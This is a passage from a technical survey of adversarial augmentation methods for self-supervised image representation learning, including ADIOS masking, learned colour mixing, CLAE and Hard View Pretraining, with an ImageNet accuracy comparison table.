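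Implicit feature modification also changes vectors, but it is meant to discourage the encoder from relying on one easy feature. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows that a low InfoNCE loss does not guarantee that an encoder has learned all the useful features. If the encoder can match views by an easy feature, such as colour, it may discard others, such as shape. Shifting every similarity by $\epsilon$ against the correct match makes a single feature less likely to be enough to match the views.

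This shift is equivalent to multiplying every negative's term in the loss by $e^{2\epsilon/\tau}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a temperature of 0.5, each negative's term becomes about 1.5 times as large, and the positive's similarity must exceed the negatives' by an extra 0.2 to reach the same loss. The paper reports less feature suppression and better generalisation.

### Learned masks and colours

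An adversary can also hide part of the picture. In ADIOS, a method that Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, a second network $M$ looks at an image and produces a mask $m = M(x)$. The encoder $f$ tries to give the masked and the original image similar representations, and the masking network tries to make them different. *Improving self-supervised representation learning via sequential adversarial masking* (2022) writes this as

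$$\min_f \max_M \; L(x, f, M) ,$$

where $L$ can be SimCLR's loss with one of the two views multiplied by the mask. The two networks take turns to update.

The masks tended to cover meaningful parts of a scene, such as whole objects, rather than random patches. An encoder can often fill in a random patch from the neighbouring pixels, but it has to infer a hidden object from its surroundings. Shi and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing self-supervised methods on datasets including ImageNet-100 and STL-10. They also found that the learned masks led to better representations than the masking schemes of popular masked image models. This comparison between masks is more useful because it bears directly on whether choosing the mask adversarially helps.

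A masking network without limits could cover the entire image, which would make the representations as different as possible and leave the encoder nothing to learn. Pixel attacks with a small budget can't do this because they leave the content visible.

Lubana and Aldeeb, in *Adversarial Augmentations for Contrastive Learning*, a short undated report, observed a milder version of the problem with colours. Their adversary replaces each colour channel with a weighted average of the red, green and blue values:

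$$C_i = a_{i1} R + a_{i2} G + a_{i3} B , \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0 , \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1 .$$

A small network chooses the weights for each image to raise the loss of SimSiam, which learns from positive pairs only. On CIFAR-10, this consistently improved accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the most common label among the training images with the most similar representations. Ordinary pixel attacks did not improve accuracy in the same set-up. Lubana and Aldeeb think images with perturbed pixels look too much like the originals to teach the encoder much, whereas a change of colour could occur in a real photograph. Over time, however, their adversary drifted towards turning every image blue, and they suggest restricting it further. The test used one small network and one dataset, so the result is only suggestive.

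They chose SimSiam because they expected false negatives to spoil attacks on a contrastive loss. Such an attack often moves a view towards another picture of its own class, and training then pushes the two apart. CLAE's results only partly support this. With SimCLR, CLAE did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 but gained 1.7 points on CIFAR-100, where false negatives are ten times rarer. With a plainer contrastive loss, it gained 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

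### Hard views or longer training

The simplest adversarial method, Hard View Pretraining, chooses among views made by the usual random cropping and recolouring. *Beyond Random Augmentations* (Ferreira, Rapant and colleagues, 2023) describes how it draws four views of each image instead of two, computes the loss for all six possible pairs, and trains on the pair with the highest loss. Because there are only four views to choose from, the task can't become arbitrarily hard.

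The table gives linear accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over three runs. iBOT is a transformer method that hides patches of the image. For SimCLR, the longer training lasted 200 passes instead of 300.

| Method and network | Ordinary, 100 passes (%) | Hard views, 100 passes (%) | Ordinary, 300 passes (%) | Hard views, 300 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small vision transformer | 73.52 | 74.67 | 75.48 | 76.56 |
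| DINO, ResNet-50 | 71.93 | 72.87 | 75.25 | 75.65 |
| SimSiam, ResNet-50 | 68.20 | 68.98 | 70.35 | 70.90 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 63.37 | 65.33 | 65.50 (200 passes) | 67.30 (200 passes) |
| iBOT, small vision transformer | 69.55 | 70.27 | 72.76 | 73.99 |

Hard views improved accuracy in all ten comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. This is the broadest evidence that an adversary improves self-supervised learning, since it covers five combinations of method and network on the full ImageNet. However, selecting the views roughly doubled DINO's training time. If SimCLR slows down by the same factor, 100 passes with hard views take as long as 200 ordinary passes, and the accuracies are 65.33% with hard views and 65.50% without. The batch sizes differed, but the result suggests that training for longer can achieve much of the same gain.

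Longer training eventually brings smaller returns, and adversarial augmentation may still improve accuracy at that point. A larger DINO transformer reached 78.8% after 400 passes with hard views, compared with the 78.2% DINO's developers reported. Ferreira and colleagues did not test whether 800 passes without hard views would have closed that gap.

In more than 40% of cases, the selected pair of crops overlapped least, compared with the one in six expected by chance. Less overlap forces the encoder to recognise that two different parts belong to the same picture. But if the crops have nothing in common, one may show a dog and the other only grass, and matching them could teach the encoder about backgrounds instead of dogs. Accuracy rose on average, so any harm from such pairs did not outweigh the benefit of the useful ones when the choice was limited to four views.

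All of these gains come from training on ImageNet or smaller datasets. CLIP's training set is about 300 times as large as ImageNet, and the effect of adversarial augmentation at that scale is hard to predict. If perturbed images help by preventing overfitting, they should help less with a larger dataset. But AdvProp and CLAE both helped larger networks more than small ones, and people usually train large networks on large datasets.
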